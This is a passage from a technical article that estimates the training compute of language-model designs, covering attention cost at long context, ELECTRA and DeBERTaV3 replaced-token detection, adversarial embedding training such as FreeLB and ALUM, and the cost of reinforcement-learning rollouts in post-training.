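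This saving reduces quality somewhat. Sharing all layers lowered a base-size model's average benchmark score from 81.6 to 80.1, with nearly the same FLOPs per token. The high scores of the largest ALBERT therefore come more from its width than from sharing.

### Context length

In the transformer formula, comparing tokens with one another adds s/6w to the cost of the layer weights, where s is the length of the sequence and w the width. The comparisons cost as much as everything else in the layers once the sequence is six times as long as the model is wide. Leaving out the output layer, their share of the FLOPs is

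$$\frac{s}{s+6w}$$

or s/(s + 12w) if the software skips the half of the comparisons that a next-token predictor does not allow.

| Width | Sequence | Share, all comparisons | Share, permitted half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,000 | 14% | 8% |
| 4,096 | 32,000 | 57% | 39% |
| 8,192 | 4,000 | 8% | 4% |
| 8,192 | 32,000 | 39% | 25% |

In a model with a width of 4,096, lengthening sequences from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens would double the training FLOPs for the same total number of tokens, if the count includes comparisons between every token and all others in its sequence.

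These shares are for a standard layer, and real models can differ a lot. In DeepSeek-V3, the permitted comparisons take 30 of the 250 billion FLOPs per token at 4,096 tokens, or 12%. Their FLOPs per token grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, so their share should reach about 52% at 32,000 tokens and 69% at 64K (65,536). Nvidia's report also gives 69% at 64K. The standard formula would give only 43% at that length for a model of DeepSeek-V3's width. DeepSeek-V3's share is higher because its attention heads together work with much longer lists of numbers than those in a standard model of the same width.

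For some models, the extra FLOPs can take relatively little time each, because attention software is highly optimised. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* found that Qwen3-235B reached 129% of its usual utilisation at 256K tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 reached only 88%.

**Sparse attention** reduces the number of comparisons. DeepSeek-V4 does this by mostly alternating two types of layer. In V4-Pro, the first type merges every four tokens into one entry. A small component called an indexer scores all the earlier entries and keeps the best 1,024, and full attention then reads only those and the latest 128 tokens. The second type merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, plus the latest 128 tokens. At the end of a million-token sequence, the first type reads 1,152 entries per layer and the second about 7,900, compared with a million for ordinary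 attention.

The indexer still has to score 250,000 entries, so its computation still grows with the square of the sequence length. Judging by the dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4*, scoring an entry takes only a sixteenth of the multiplications needed to read one. Even so, at a million tokens the indexer does about 14 times as many multiplications as the attention it selects entries for, although each takes less compute because the indexer uses a 4-bit format.

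On sequences of 64K tokens, the same dimensions imply that V4-Pro would use about 14% of its forward FLOPs for attention comparisons, including the indexer, while DeepSeek-V3 would use 69%. DeepSeek emphasises that V4-Pro needs only 27% of the FLOPs per token of its predecessor, V3.2, at a million tokens. That figure is for generating text, and V3.2 already had sparse attention, so it doesn't measure how much sparse attention saves in training. The smaller V4-Flash used ordinary attention for its first trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention when the sequences reached 64K, so sparse attention reduced the FLOPs for most of its 32 trillion tokens.

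**Linear attention** keeps the computation per token the same at any text length. The layer updates a fixed-size summary as each token arrives, instead of comparing that token with every earlier one. Zhao and colleagues name Mamba-2 and Lightning Attention as examples. A fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail of a long text, which is one reason designers often combine linear and ordinary attention layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models, for instance, mix Mamba layers with ordinary attention and experts.

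The saving depends on how many layers keep full attention. If one layer in eight did, the comparisons in a model of width 4,096 would take 14% of the FLOPs at 32,000 tokens instead of 57%. With full attention in every layer, they take 14% at 4,000 tokens. Updating the summaries would add some FLOPs.

### BERT-style and GPT-2-style models

Sharir and colleagues wrote in 2020 that BERT-style models need fewer FLOPs than GPT-2-style models of comparable size when the data and number of training steps are also comparable. They gave no calculation, but the claim can be tested with the transformer formula.

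Because it predicts only the hidden 15% of tokens, a BERT-style model can skip 85% of the work in the output layer, which costs 6wV FLOPs per token for a vocabulary of size V. A GPT-2-style model needs the whole output layer but can skip half the attention comparisons, which cost 12lsw per token in a model with l layers. The BERT-style model is cheaper if its saving is larger:

$$0.85 \times 6wV > \tfrac{1}{2}\times 12\,l\,s\,w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 0.85\,V > l\,s$$

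The width cancels out. What matters is whether the vocabulary is large compared with the number of layers times the length of the sequence.

| Dimensions | 0.85V | ls | Cost of BERT-style training relative to GPT-2-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base: 12 layers, 512 tokens | 25,900 | 6,100 | 13% lower |
| Largest GPT-2: 48 layers, 1,024 tokens | 42,700 | 49,200 | 1% higher |
| Dense model with V4-Flash's depth, width and vocabulary: 43 layers, 4,096 tokens | 108,800 | 176,100 | 3% higher |

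The claim was therefore right for BERT-Base but not for the largest GPT-2, where the two savings nearly cancel. The advantage reverses with longer sequences. At 32,000 tokens, BERT-style training of the model in the last row would take about 35% more FLOPs. These comparisons assume that the software skips the forbidden comparisons between tokens. If it computes them and discards the results, the BERT-style model always takes fewer FLOPs, 17% fewer for BERT-Base.

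But an equal number of training steps is a poor basis for comparing BERT-style and GPT-2-style models, because they learn from different numbers of predictions per step. At BERT-Base's dimensions, training takes 3.9 billion FLOPs per predicted token for a BERT-style model and 0.7 billion for a GPT-2-style model. FLOPs per prediction don't show which is more efficient either, because a BERT-style model can use the words on both sides of a gap. In results collected by Clark and colleagues, BERT-Base scored 82.2 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while GPT-2's predecessor scored 78.8 with 38% fewer FLOPs.

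### Comparing architectures at equal quality

A design that needs less computation per step may need more steps to reach the same quality. Lan and colleagues compared their largest ALBERT model with BERT-large. After 125,000 updates each, ALBERT scored 3.5 points higher on average, 88.7 to 85.2. But BERT-large's updates are much faster. When it trained for 34 hours and ALBERT for 32, BERT-large completed 400,000 updates and cut the gap to 1.5 points. ALBERT still scored higher, but it had used about 2.3 times as many FLOPs, so a comparison at equal FLOPs would have been less favourable to it.

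In a more recent comparison, from 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the V4-Flash base model beats the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. V3.2 was developed from DeepSeek-V3, so its training took at least as many FLOPs as V3's.

| | V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 37 billion |
| Tokens | 32 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
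| FLOPs by the 6ND rule | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash needs 65% fewer FLOPs per token, but DeepSeek trained it on 2.2 times as many tokens, so the saving over the whole run is only 24%. V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on most tests, so it might have matched V3.2 with fewer tokens, and the saving at equal quality would then be larger. The architecture's share of this saving is hard to determine because DeepSeek also improved the training data and changed the optimiser, the method that turns gradients into parameter updates. To separate these effects, DeepSeek would have had to train the old architecture again on the new data with the new optimiser, which would have taken at least another 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs if it used as many tokens as before.

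## The extra generator in ELECTRA and in adversarial pretraining

BERT-style models make predictions for only the 15% of tokens that are hidden. ELECTRA, which Clark and colleagues introduced, makes a prediction for every token by running a second, smaller model alongside the first. Each step therefore takes more compute, so the whole run takes less only if the model needs far fewer steps.

### One training step

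ELECTRA trains two transformers, a generator and a discriminator. Suppose the text contains the sentence "the farmer sold the horse". One step goes as follows:

1. The program hides a random 15% of the tokens, here "sold", behind a special mask symbol.
2. The generator assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary for each hidden position, and the program draws a replacement from those probabilities, say "bought".
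3. The discriminator reads "the farmer bought the horse" and estimates, for each of the five words, the probability D that it is the original.
4. The program adds the two models' losses and updates both.

If m is the set of hidden positions and the text has n tokens, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_{t\in m}\log p_G(x_t\mid x^{\text{masked}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\begin{cases}\log D(x^{\text{corrupt}},t) & \text{if token } t \text{ is the original}\\ \log\left(1-D(x^{\text{corrupt}},t)\right) & \text{if it is a replacement}\end{cases}$$

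The first sum covers only the hidden positions and the second covers all of them. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$$

with λ = 50. The weight is large because a yes-or-no question produces much smaller losses than a choice among 30,000 tokens. If the generator happens to restore the original word, it counts as original. After training, the developers throw the generator away and keep the discriminator, so the finished model costs no more to use than a BERT of the same size.

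### The break-even rule

Let C be the cost of one step of BERT-style training, and suppose the generator adds a fraction g to it. If BERT needs S_B steps to reach a certain quality and ELECTRA needs S_E, ELECTRA saves compute only when

$$S_E\,(1+g)\,C < S_B\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{S_E}{S_B} < \frac{1}{1+g}$$

A generator as large as the discriminator roughly doubles the cost of a step, so ELECTRA would have to get there in under half the steps. With smaller generators the condition is easier to meet. Clark and colleagues gave BERT extra steps so that both methods used the same number of FLOPs, and g follows from their step counts:

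| Model size | Generator's width relative to discriminator | BERT steps | ELECTRA steps | g | Break-even share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1/4 | 1.45 million | 1 million | 0.45 | 69% |
| Base | 1/3 | 1 million | 766,000 | 0.31 | 77% |
| Large | 1/4 | 464,000 | 400,000 | 0.16 | 86% |

(The paper's main text rounds the 1.45 million to 1.5 million.)

These values of g look too high. A generator a third as wide should need only about a ninth as many FLOPs in its layers. Most of the difference comes from counting embedding lookups as dense, because ELECTRA's two models each need a lookup. Recounting the base model that way gives g = 0.30, in line with the table. Without the lookups, g falls to about 0.13 for the base model and 0.08 for the large one. ELECTRA-Base would then have used about 14% fewer FLOPs than the BERT it was matched with, so the comparisons "at equal FLOPs"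 slightly favour BERT.

### Results at equal compute

ELECTRA scored higher on the GLUE language-understanding tests at all three sizes:

| Model size | Training FLOPs | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| Base | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Large | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The base model even beat BERT-large, which scored 84.0 with three times the compute.

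ELECTRA's compute savings at equal quality are clearest for the small model, because Clark and colleagues also tested it partway through training. After an eighth of its run, ELECTRA-Small scored 76.0, higher than the fully trained BERT-Small. It had taken 125,000 steps, or 9% of BERT-Small's 1.45 million, and it saves compute as long as it needs less than 69% of them. Training to that point took 12 hours on one GPU, compared with four days for BERT-Small.

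The main comparison for large models is with RoBERTa. ELECTRA scored 89.0 after 400,000 steps and RoBERTa 88.9 after 500,000, but RoBERTa's batches were four times as large, and ELECTRA used only 22% of the compute. However, the two models had different training data, and RoBERTa had already scored 87.9 after a fifth of its run, using slightly less compute than ELECTRA. The gap at similar compute is therefore about 1.1 points, smaller than ELECTRA's 1.8-point lead over the large BERT baseline in the table, which suggests that the baseline was not very well tuned.

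In *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA*, Mercier (2021) rebuilt ELECTRA-Small from scratch and trained it on a single consumer GPU in under four days. The rebuilt model averaged 79.2 on GLUE, compared with 80.4 for the original code on the same dataset. Mercier could not fully reproduce how the original paper averaged its scores, but still found ELECTRA the most efficient of the methods compared.

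### Where the gain comes from

Unlike BERT, ELECTRA learns from every token, gives its main model no mask symbols, and trains that model to classify tokens rather than predict them. Clark and colleagues trained intermediate versions to separate the effects of these differences.

| Version | GLUE |
|---|---|
| BERT | 82.2 |
| BERT with generated words in place of mask symbols | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA, with the discriminator's loss on only the 15% of tokens that training hid | 82.4 |
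| BERT with generated words, predicting the identity of every token | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | 85.0 |

Removing the mask symbols raises the score by only 0.2 points. Limiting ELECTRA's loss to 15% of the tokens lowers its score by 2.6 points, which is nearly its whole advantage over BERT. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning at every position. The version that predicts every token closes three-quarters of the gap between BERT and ELECTRA, so the yes-or-no task contributes fairly little to quality.

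The discriminator does reduce the compute per step, though, compared with a model that predicts the identity of every token. Such a model would lose the saving that BERT-style models make in the output layer, while the discriminator outputs only one number per token.

The last 0.7 points are harder to explain. ELECTRA speculates that the discriminator makes better use of its parameters because it does not have to model every word that could appear in a position. This would fit the larger gains for small models, which have fewer parameters to spare.

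### New settings to tune

The generator adds hyper-parameters that BERT does not have, and the most important is its size. Clark and colleagues trained with generators of various sizes for 500,000 steps each and got the best results when the generator was a quarter to a half the size of the discriminator. Larger generators did worse despite using more compute, possibly because their replacements were too hard to detect.

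Choosing the wrong generator size can ruin the run. When Mercier made the generator larger than recommended, the discriminator sometimes collapsed and could no longer distinguish replaced tokens from original ones. Finding this out took four runs, each a quarter of the normal length, which together used as much compute as the main pre-training run.

The original researchers also tried five values between 1 and 100 for another setting, λ. They raised the masking rate for the large model from 15% to 25% because its generator restored so many of the original words that few replacements were left. They also had to choose which weights the two models should share. In a test with equal-sized models, sharing the embeddings raised the GLUE score from 83.6 to 84.3. Sharing all the weights added only another 0.1 and would have ruled out a smaller generator.

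### Why ELECTRA is not adversarial

ELECTRA pairs a generator with a discriminator, as generative adversarial networks (GANs) do, but it trains the generator differently. In a GAN, each update to the generator aims to increase the discriminator's errors. ELECTRA's generator trains by maximum likelihood, as BERT does, so each update makes the true hidden words more probable, and the discriminator's errors don't affect the generator. Sharir and colleagues are right that each step takes more compute and that ELECTRA needs fewer steps, but they are wrong to call it an "adversarial training scheme", and Clark and colleagues state explicitly that their method is not adversarial.

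ELECTRA also tests an adversarial version. The main difficulty is that text consists of discrete words. An image generator can change a pixel slightly, and the discriminator's gradient shows which direction would raise the discriminator's loss. A word can't be changed slightly, so the gradient can't pass back through the sampling step to the generator. ELECTRA instead trains the generator with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's loss on each generated word as the reward.

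The adversarial generator restored 58% of hidden words correctly, compared with 65% for a generator of the same size trained by maximum likelihood. The researchers mainly blame the inefficiency of reinforcement learning when there are about 30,000 possible words to choose from. Maximum likelihood uses the correct word at every hidden position, while the reward only shows how well one sampled word did. The adversarial generator also put most of its probability on a single word in each position, so its replacements had little variety. A discriminator trained with it still beat BERT but did worse than ordinary ELECTRA.

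### Attacks on the input

Some pretraining methods are adversarial but have no generator. They look for a small shift δ in the embeddings of the input text that changes the model's output as much as possible, then train the model to keep its output stable when δ is added. The extra computation comes from finding δ, which takes additional passes through the full-size model.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) report in *FreeLB* that the standard procedure, which improves δ over K attack steps, needs K forward and backward passes per update. Ordinary training needs one, so the procedure takes about K times as much compute. FreeLB also takes K passes, but it makes better use of them by averaging the parameter gradients from all K passes for the update. It is therefore "free" only compared with the standard attack, and three attack steps still triple the compute of ordinary training.

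The researchers applied FreeLB only to fine-tuning, the short final training on a particular task, where multiplying the compute by K is easier to manage. It raised BERT-Base's GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4. Even in fine-tuning, the extra compute can decide whether FreeLB is used. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for a competition on logical reasoning, the smaller version of which used FreeLB. Its developers dropped FreeLB from the larger version because a method that needed less compute had given an identical score.

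For pretraining, the main example is ALUM, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied to BERT and RoBERTa. It minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x),\,y\big)+\alpha\,\max_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

where f(x) is the model's prediction and y the correct answer. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises the model if a small shift changes its prediction. With one attack step, the researchers count two more forward passes and one more backward pass than in ordinary training. Each further attack step would add another of both. With each backward pass counted as two forward passes, K attack steps multiply the cost of an update by

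$$\frac{(K+2)+2(K+1)}{1+2}=K+\frac{4}{3}$$

For K = 1, this is 2.3. (If anything it is slightly low, because the final backward pass has to cover both the original and the shifted text.)

The paper's timings roughly agree. It says an adversarial step takes "approximately 1.5 times longer", which could mean 1.5 or 2.5 times as long. But it also compares ALUM with a BERT model that trained for 1.6 million steps in roughly the same time. ALUM trained for a million steps and used the attack only in the second half, so an adversarial step must have taken about as long as 2.2 ordinary ones.

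| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, reasoning about sentence pairs (accuracy) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1, question answering (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, with unanswerable questions (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| SQuAD with misleading sentences added (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |

The attack was worth the extra computation here, since ALUM scored higher on all four tests than the BERT with the same training time. The gain was largest on the questions with misleading sentences. Comparing only the two models trained for a million steps would have roughly doubled ALUM's apparent advantage on SQuAD 1.1, from 1.2 points to 2.3.

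### Replacing tokens without a generator

Since most of ELECTRA's gain comes from learning at every position, a source of replacements that takes less compute than the generator might work as well. *Efficient Pre-training Objectives for Transformers* (Di Liello, Gabburo and Moschitti, 2021) tested this with models of BERT-Base's size. One version replaced tokens at random. Another grouped the vocabulary into 100 clusters, counted which swaps the model failed to detect, and chose those more often. A third also replaced tokens at random but trained the model to restore the originals, as in BERT.

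| Training task | FLOPs (10¹⁹) | GLUE | SQuAD 1.1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore masked tokens | 1.64 | 79.8 | 88.1 |
| Detect random replacements | 1.54 | 80.0 | 86.2 |
| Detect replacements chosen by cluster | 1.54 | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| Restore randomly replaced tokens | 1.64 | 80.9 | 88.7 |
| ELECTRA | 1.98 | 82.5 | 88.7 |
| ELECTRA, restoring every token | 2.55 | 79.6 | 88.1 |

Detecting random replacements took 6% fewer FLOPs than restoring masked tokens and matched it on GLUE, but did clearly worse on SQuAD. A random word is usually easy to spot, so the model probably learns less from it. ELECTRA did best on GLUE, but used 21% more FLOPs than the masked model. The researchers had copied the 766,000 steps from the original paper, but this did not equalise the compute in their set-up. Their figures imply g = 0.58, nearly twice the original value.

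The version of ELECTRA that restored every token took the most compute to train and had the lowest GLUE score. This seems to conflict with the original ablations, in which a similar model scored almost as high as ELECTRA. That model had an extra mechanism for copying unchanged tokens, which may explain the difference.

Di Liello and colleagues also conclude that ELECTRA depends heavily on a thorough hyper-parameter search, because their version, which lacked the original's special settings, scored 82.5 against the original's 85.1. This evidence is weak because their masked baseline also scored well below the original BERT (79.8 against 82.2), so ELECTRA's lead was almost the same in both papers. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that they trained on about a third as many tokens, since most of their sequences were only 128 tokens long.

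### DeBERTaV3

The best-known successor to ELECTRA is Microsoft's DeBERTaV3. The original DeBERTa was a masked language model whose attention handled a word's content and position separately. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) kept this attention but trained the model to detect replaced tokens instead. In base-size models trained for 125,000 steps, accuracy on MNLI rose from 86.3 to 88.8 and F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 82.5 to 86.3.

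These two models trained for the same number of steps but used different amounts of compute. DeBERTaV3's generator is as wide as the discriminator and half as deep, so g is close to 0.5 and the new version used nearly 1.5 times as many FLOPs. The extra compute probably doesn't explain a gain this large. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT for 60% more steps, it improved by only 0.5 points on MNLI and 1.3 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 2.5 and 3.8 here.

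He and colleagues also found a problem with sharing embeddings between ELECTRA's generator and discriminator. Restoring masked words pulls the embeddings of similar words together, because such words appear in similar contexts, while detecting replacements pushes them apart, because the discriminator has to tell a word from a close substitute. Each update to the shared table is a compromise between these two effects, which the researchers call a "tug-of-war". Giving each model its own table made training converge faster but lowered the final scores, because the discriminator no longer benefited from what the generator had learned.

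Their solution was to build the discriminator's table from two parts:

$$E_D=\text{sg}(E_G)+E_\Delta$$

E_G is the generator's table, and "sg" (stop gradient) prevents the discriminator's loss from changing it. E_Δ is a correction that starts at zero and is trained only on the discriminator's loss. This raised the scores further, to 89.3 on MNLI and 87.2 on SQuAD 2.0, with the same amount of computation per step.

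### Encoder comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Models of this type, which process text but do not generate it, are called encoders and remain common in search and classification. The main rival to DeBERTaV3 is now ModernBERT, which is trained to restore masked tokens but has a faster design. Two recent studies trained both kinds of model on the same text.

*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) compares the two kinds of model in French. The DeBERTaV3-style model scored higher on every task, for example 84.8 against 83.3 on a French version of MNLI. It was also far more token-efficient, having processed only 275 billion tokens compared with ModernBERT's trillion. But its training took about 2,700 GPU-hours, roughly twice ModernBERT's 1,300.

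Per token, the DeBERTa model took about 7.5 times as long to train as ModernBERT. The generator can account for only a small part of this gap, since even one as large as the discriminator would only double the work. Antoun and colleagues attribute much of the gap to software. ModernBERT used a fast attention implementation and skipped the padding that fills out short texts, and the DeBERTa code did neither.

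Znotins (2026), in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, compared DeBERTaV3-style and ModernBERT models trained on 100 billion tokens each. The DeBERTaV3-style model was strongest overall. It scored 76% on a commonsense reasoning test, compared with 64% for a ModernBERT of similar size and 71% for one more than three times as large. The larger ModernBERT was better at answering questions about a text. ModernBERT's optimisations made training about twice as fast, so it could have processed more text in the same chip time, but the study did not test whether that would have closed the gap.

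Models trained to detect replacements can also do poorly at search, which GLUE does not measure. For search, a developer turns each text into a single list of numbers and looks for texts with similar lists. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, cite a comparison in which DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 on a set of search tasks and BERT-base scored 38.9 after identical fine-tuning. They argue that a discriminator only has to output yes or no for each token, so its last layer can discard information about which word the token represents. A developer who needs both classification and search might therefore have to train two models.

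Their remedy is to add a task in which a token must be identified from the discriminator's outputs at two nearby positions, one on each side of it. Their English model has 31 million parameters and scored 86.0 on GLUE, against 83.5 for a masked model of about the same size. The two scored the same on a broad benchmark of search and similarity tasks. They were trained on different data, so the extra task may not explain all of the improvement on GLUE.

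Shtopko and colleagues also reduced the generator's compute by training it first and then freezing it. The generator has half as many layers as the discriminator, all of the same width, so training the two together would add 50% to the discriminator's FLOPs, counting only the layers. A frozen generator needs no backward pass, which reduces the addition to 17%. Training the generator beforehand took 90 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used to train the discriminator with it, and adds another 5%, for a total of 22%. In the original ELECTRA experiments, freezing the generator gave no improvement, and the discriminator sometimes failed to learn at all unless it started from the generator's weights. The newer recipe avoids this failure by making the replacements more random, and so easier to detect, early in training.

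The additional task takes more compute than this saves. The researchers describe it as adding "one small FFN" (a feed-forward block), which is accurate for the number of new parameters. But to identify a token, the model must score all 128,100 vocabulary entries, and it does this at nearly every position. This takes about 33 million FLOPs per token in the forward pass, more than the 28 million in the discriminator's own layers.

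Predicting the next token, as GPT-style models do, also lets a model learn from every position, and it needs neither a generator nor replaced tokens. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with 100 billion training tokens, models that first learned to predict the next token and then to restore masked ones did better than models that only restored masked tokens. Since many next-token models are available for download, a developer could start from one and pay only for the second stage.

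## Rollouts, teacher models and synthetic data

ELECTRA's generator is a small model that adds a fraction to the compute each step needs. Current language models are trained on far more generated text, which comes from their own answers, the judgements of teacher models, and stored text that other models wrote. In Beam's reinforcement learning, up to 8,576 chips generated text while at most 1,920 updated the model.

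### The FLOPs of one update

In reinforcement learning, a model writes complete answers, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable. Beam and Olmo 3 both use variants of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates several rollouts for each prompt and compares each reward r with the average for that prompt:

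$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOPs, and training on it takes 6N. With P prompts, G rollouts per prompt and T tokens per rollout, one update takes

$$F = 2N\,PGT + 6N\,k\,PGT$$

where k is the share of generated tokens that the model trains on. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of total tokens.

The share k is often below 1 because some rollouts contribute nothing to training. If the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, each reward equals the average and the gradient is zero. Developers often drop these groups before the training step, but only after spending compute to generate them.

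Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on batches of 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Suppose that the rollouts average 10,000 tokens and that 16 of the 48 prompts produce identical rewards:

| | Tokens | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 768 rollouts | 7.7 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Train on the 512 useful ones | 5.1 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
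| Total | | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ |

If a model trains on only two-thirds of the tokens it generates, each token it learns from costs 9N FLOPs instead of 8N. The general formula is 6N + 2N/k, where k is the fraction of generated tokens used for training, so at k = 1/3 generation takes as many FLOPs as training. That could happen with DAPO, which, according to Ettinger and colleagues, generates responses to three times as many prompts as a batch needs in case too many are useless. Olmo 3 generated responses only until the batch was full.

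The balance is very different for agents, which work through a task in many turns and have to read the results of their actions. *Divergent Paths* (2026) puts generation, including this reading, at 89% of the FLOPs in one such set-up. By the formula, this means the model processed about 24 tokens for every one it trained on. Beam also had to read a lot. More than 94% of its input was already cached, but for much of the run the uncached tokens still outnumbered those it generated, partly because the model had to reread its whole history at the next turn after each change to the weights.

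Some recipes need further passes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts 10N FLOPs per token when a frozen copy of the model also processes each rollout to help keep the new model from drifting too far. Recomputing the probabilities of the generated tokens in a separate pass brings this to 12N.

Scoring can also take more FLOPs than generation. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) compared simple rules with a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score the outputs of a 3-billion-parameter model during training. In the runs that earned the highest rewards, updates took 72% of the FLOPs with rules and 44% with the reward model. Nearly all of this drop follows from the sizes of the models. Per token, generation takes about 6 billion FLOPs, the reward model 14 billion and the update 15 billion (slightly less than 6N, because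 only some small added matrices were trainable). The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much updating a model needs. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that papers report the FLOPs for generation, updates and scoring separately.

### Why generation is slow

Generation often uses fewer FLOPs than updates but takes more time. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) estimates 0.35 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for generation and 1.07 × 10¹⁸ for updates in training a 4-billion-parameter model. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trained an agent to act in a simulated environment, generation took about 95% of the elapsed time.

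The difference arises because a model cannot generate a token until it has generated the one before. In training, the whole text already exists, so a chip can fetch a weight matrix from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. In generation, the chip must fetch the weights again for every new token. As *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) notes, generation is therefore often limited by memory speed, while training is usually limited by arithmetic.

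Generating many answers at once makes better use of the chip, because each weight it fetches is then used for one token of every answer. If each weight takes two bytes and b answers are in progress, the chip does about b FLOPs for every byte of weights it reads. An H100 can do about 300 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it needs roughly 300 answers in progress to compute at full speed. But each answer needs its own cache of earlier tokens, and long answers fill the memory well before 300 are in progress.

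Rollouts also vary in length. The median Beam rollout took about 12 minutes, but about one update in five used at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours. Waiting for the slowest would leave most chips idle. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generating them in fixed batches would have wasted up to 54% of the compute.

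Both developers avoided the wait by starting new answers as others finished and by changing the weights while answers were still in progress. For Olmo 3, changing the weights mid-answer made the process up to four times as fast. With its newer software, the team repeated the 7-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning in 6 days instead of 15. But the model learns from slightly outdated text, which in Beam's case came from a version five updates old on average.

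### Post-training Olmo 3 32B

Olmo 3 32B has a reasoning variant, Think, which writes out long chains of reasoning, and an instruction variant, Instruct, which gives shorter answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives the chip time and estimated data-centre energy for each:

| Post-training stage | GPU-hours | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Think: generating rollouts | 68,500 | 85.8 |
| Think: updating the model | 27,400 | 12.1 |
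| Think: learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 661 | 0.5 |
| Think, total | 96,561 | 98.5 |
| Instruct, total | 7,128 | 5.7 |

Think took 17 times as much energy as Instruct, and 87% of Think's energy went to generating rollouts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. Generation took a smaller share of the chip time, 71%, because the chips that updated the model were idle 75% of the time and drew little power while idle. At $2 per chip-hour, post-training would cost $193,000 for Think and $14,000 for Instruct.

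The factor of 17 excludes an earlier stage, shared by both variants, in which the model learned from worked examples of reasoning. This stage used another 24.9 MWh. A developer who wanted only one variant would still have to run it, and including it for both reduces the ratio to about 4.

Generation used the GPUs much less efficiently than the training updates did. Think trained on 18.7 billion tokens in this stage, which takes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs by the 6ND rule. Generating those tokens takes a third as many FLOPs, 1.2 × 10²¹, but it used 2.5 times as much GPU time as the updates, so it ran at about 0.5% of the H100's peak speed. The true figure is higher because this count leaves out discarded rollouts and attention, but even with two discarded tokens for every one kept, it would be only 1.5%. Generation and updates together took a little over 0.4% as many FLOPs as pre-training but 9% as many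 GPU-hours.

Estimates of reinforcement learning's cost therefore depend heavily on the assumed utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives a range of 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix's range implies about three times the cost implied by the middle of the main text's range. Utilisation averaged about 1.4% across Olmo 3 Think's generation and updates, which falls only within the appendix's range.

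### How far reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning used to take little compute compared with pre-training. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Beam's reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on 10,500 chips, which is about 7.1 million GPU-hours and more than twice what its pre-training used.

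To find out what more compute buys, Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with mathematics problems. They describe the success rate R after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B is the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

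Under this formula, the last part of the gain takes a lot of compute. With B = 2, about the value for the best recipe, a model needs three times C_mid to get 90% of the possible gain and ten times C_mid to get 99%. Some changes raise the maximum possible score. Allowing 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, although each update takes more compute when rollouts are longer. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the smaller model used.

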